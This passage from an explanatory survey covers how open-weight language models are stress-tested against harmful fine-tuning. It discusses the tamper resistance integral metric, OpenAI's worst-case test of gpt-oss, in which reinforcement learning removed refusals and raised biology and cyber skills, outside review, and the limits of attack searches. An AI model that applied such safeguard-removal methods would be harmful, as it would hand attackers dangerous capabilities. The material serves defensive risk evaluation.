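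For a fine-tuning service, the relevant figure often lies between the two. If an attacker can run three jobs before the provider closes the account, the tester should directly estimate the best result from three attempts.

### Scoring the whole attack

A final score does not show how long a defence lasted. One model may hold for 400 steps and another fail at step 50, yet both may look the same at step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a single number for the whole course of an attack. They measure the model before the attack and after every 100 steps of fine-tuning. Safety is the share of the WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. For an attack of T steps, the tamper resistance integral (TRI) is

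TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

The published values range from 0.145 to 0.358, so they must be averages over the attack, with the integral divided by T. Because the metric multiplies the two scores at each step, a model gets little credit for being safe at one step and capable at another.

In the leader-follower game, this average is the provider's expected score if attackers' budgets are spread evenly between zero and T steps and each attacker uses the model they have when their budget runs out. It can therefore favour a defence that fails badly near step T.

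Suppose models C and D both keep a capability of 0.7 throughout. Model C gets 75% of the hazardous questions wrong until step 400, after which its error rate falls steadily to 30% at step 500. Model D gets 60% wrong throughout. The TRI is 0.49 for C and 0.42 for D. But an attacker who can run all 500 steps gets a model that answers 70% of the hazardous questions correctly if they start with C, and only 40% if they start with D.

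Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, scored highest, at 0.358. The TAR model scored lowest, at 0.145, because its capability averaged only 0.144 over the attack, although its safety averaged 0.917. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would usually achieve more than 14% accuracy, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer, which counts as safe on the hazardous questions.

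A TRI difference of 0.005 is too small to support their further conclusion that a Llama 3 8B model defended by latent adversarial training (0.321) outperformed an undefended model (0.316). Changing the number of examples per update from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's TRI by 0.022, and each test had only 100 questions. The models also differed in version, since the defended one was Llama 3 and the undefended one was Llama 3.1.

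TamperTest's attacks used four datasets but a single learning rate, and none ran longer than 500 steps. It describes a few fixed attacks in detail, while TamperBench searches more thoroughly for strong attacks but summarizes each by its best result. A tester could combine the two approaches by searching for the best attack at several budgets and plotting harm and capability for each.

### When the provider attacks its own model

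*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI ran it to decide whether to publish the model at all, given what an attacker could turn it into, and did not compare defences.

OpenAI, the leader, could publish the weights or keep them. To judge the first option, it had to estimate the follower's reply, so its researchers played the follower. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data, strong tools for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Like Rosati and colleagues, they assumed that this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch.

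The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its score on a difficult science benchmark. The researchers then went further than most studies of harmful fine-tuning by training the model to be more capable in two dangerous fields. They trained one version to use a web browser for biology problems and another to solve cybersecurity competition puzzles.

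They compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. On four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

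In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which a small amount of specialized training does not fix. They extrapolate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

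The second comparison was with open-weight models that attackers could already download and use instead. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one existing model came close.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison lacks the second step of the procedure. They point out that this underestimates what attackers could already do, which makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. Their estimate of its absolute danger is probably too low, because they had limited data and simple tools and did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

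According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

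A provider needs an absolute limit on how dangerous a model can be, as well as comparisons with existing models. With comparisons alone, every new release may pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger keeps growing.

### Outside review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 of the 22 and reports that OpenAI adopted nine of those. As a result, OpenAI added training data for the skill on which the model was furthest behind human experts, and reported more clearly which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability.

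The review had a narrow scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could suggest only changes that would take at most 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with larger budgets, or a company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate biology and then publishes the result.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check much of the search for the attacker's best response, but not the rule OpenAI used to make a decision from the result. If a provider can choose the threshold after seeing the results, the test does little to constrain the release.

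### Other providers

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had measured dangerous capabilities after removing their models' safeguards. Their toolkit lets developers do this by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model answers by its accuracy on a separate test of hazardous knowledge, then comparing the product before and after an attack. The difference grew with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

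The product is a rough estimate because the two tests use different questions. A model that complies with half of the dangerous requests and correctly answers half of the questions about hazardous facts scores 25%, even if it complies only with requests it can't answer correctly.

In 2026, before publishing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the American AI company Thinking Machines tested versions that it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, these versions gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and were comparable to existing open models. The company concluded from this test, its other evaluations and tests by four outside organizations that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

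The published account is much shorter than OpenAI's and gives no scores or attack budget. It mentions training the models to comply but doesn't mention training them in dangerous skills, so the simulated attacker was probably weaker than OpenAI's.

OpenAI did not repeat its own test for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of later models for classifying content. It reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied, because it had made these models by fine-tuning gpt-oss without additional biology or cybersecurity data. This is a sensible way to save money when a new model differs only slightly from one the provider has already tested, but it would not justify skipping the test for a more capable model.

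### The cost of searching, and what remains unknown

A thorough search is expensive. Eight attacks with 40 trials each require 320 fine-tuning runs per model, or about 6,700 for the 21 models in TamperBench. Each attacked model must then be tested for harm and capability. Few academic groups could afford this for very large models.

Testers can save money by stopping as soon as a defence fails. If the fifth run produces a capable model with an ASR of 85%, and the provider would accept at most 20%, the defence has failed regardless of what another 300 runs would show. Only defences that pass a cheap search need the full one. Stopping early makes the average meaningless, though, so a tester who wants to rank the failed defences has to finish the same search for each.

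Even a thorough search cannot prove that no better attack exists. Suppose that 2% of the settings in the search range defeat a defence. A tester who tries 40 at random has a 55% chance of finding at least one, while an attacker who tries 200 has a 98% chance. A search that uses earlier results may do better than random trials, but it can still miss a small group of settings that work. If the best attack uses a kind of data or a method outside the search range, no number of trials within that range will find it.

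A guarantee would need a mathematical proof covering every attack within the budget, and no defence for language models seems to have one. Finite tests are still useful, because a long, well-funded search that finds no successful attack is better evidence than a short one. OpenAI's test provides some evidence because few attackers have comparable staff and training tools.

That advantage shrinks with time, because published weights stay available while attack methods improve and computing power becomes cheaper. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, argue in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set more cautious capability limits for open releases, because they lose control after publication. The same reasoning supports leaving a margin below the limit to allow for attacks the tester did not find.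 The size of this margin is a matter of judgement, since testers cannot tell from the search how much they missed.
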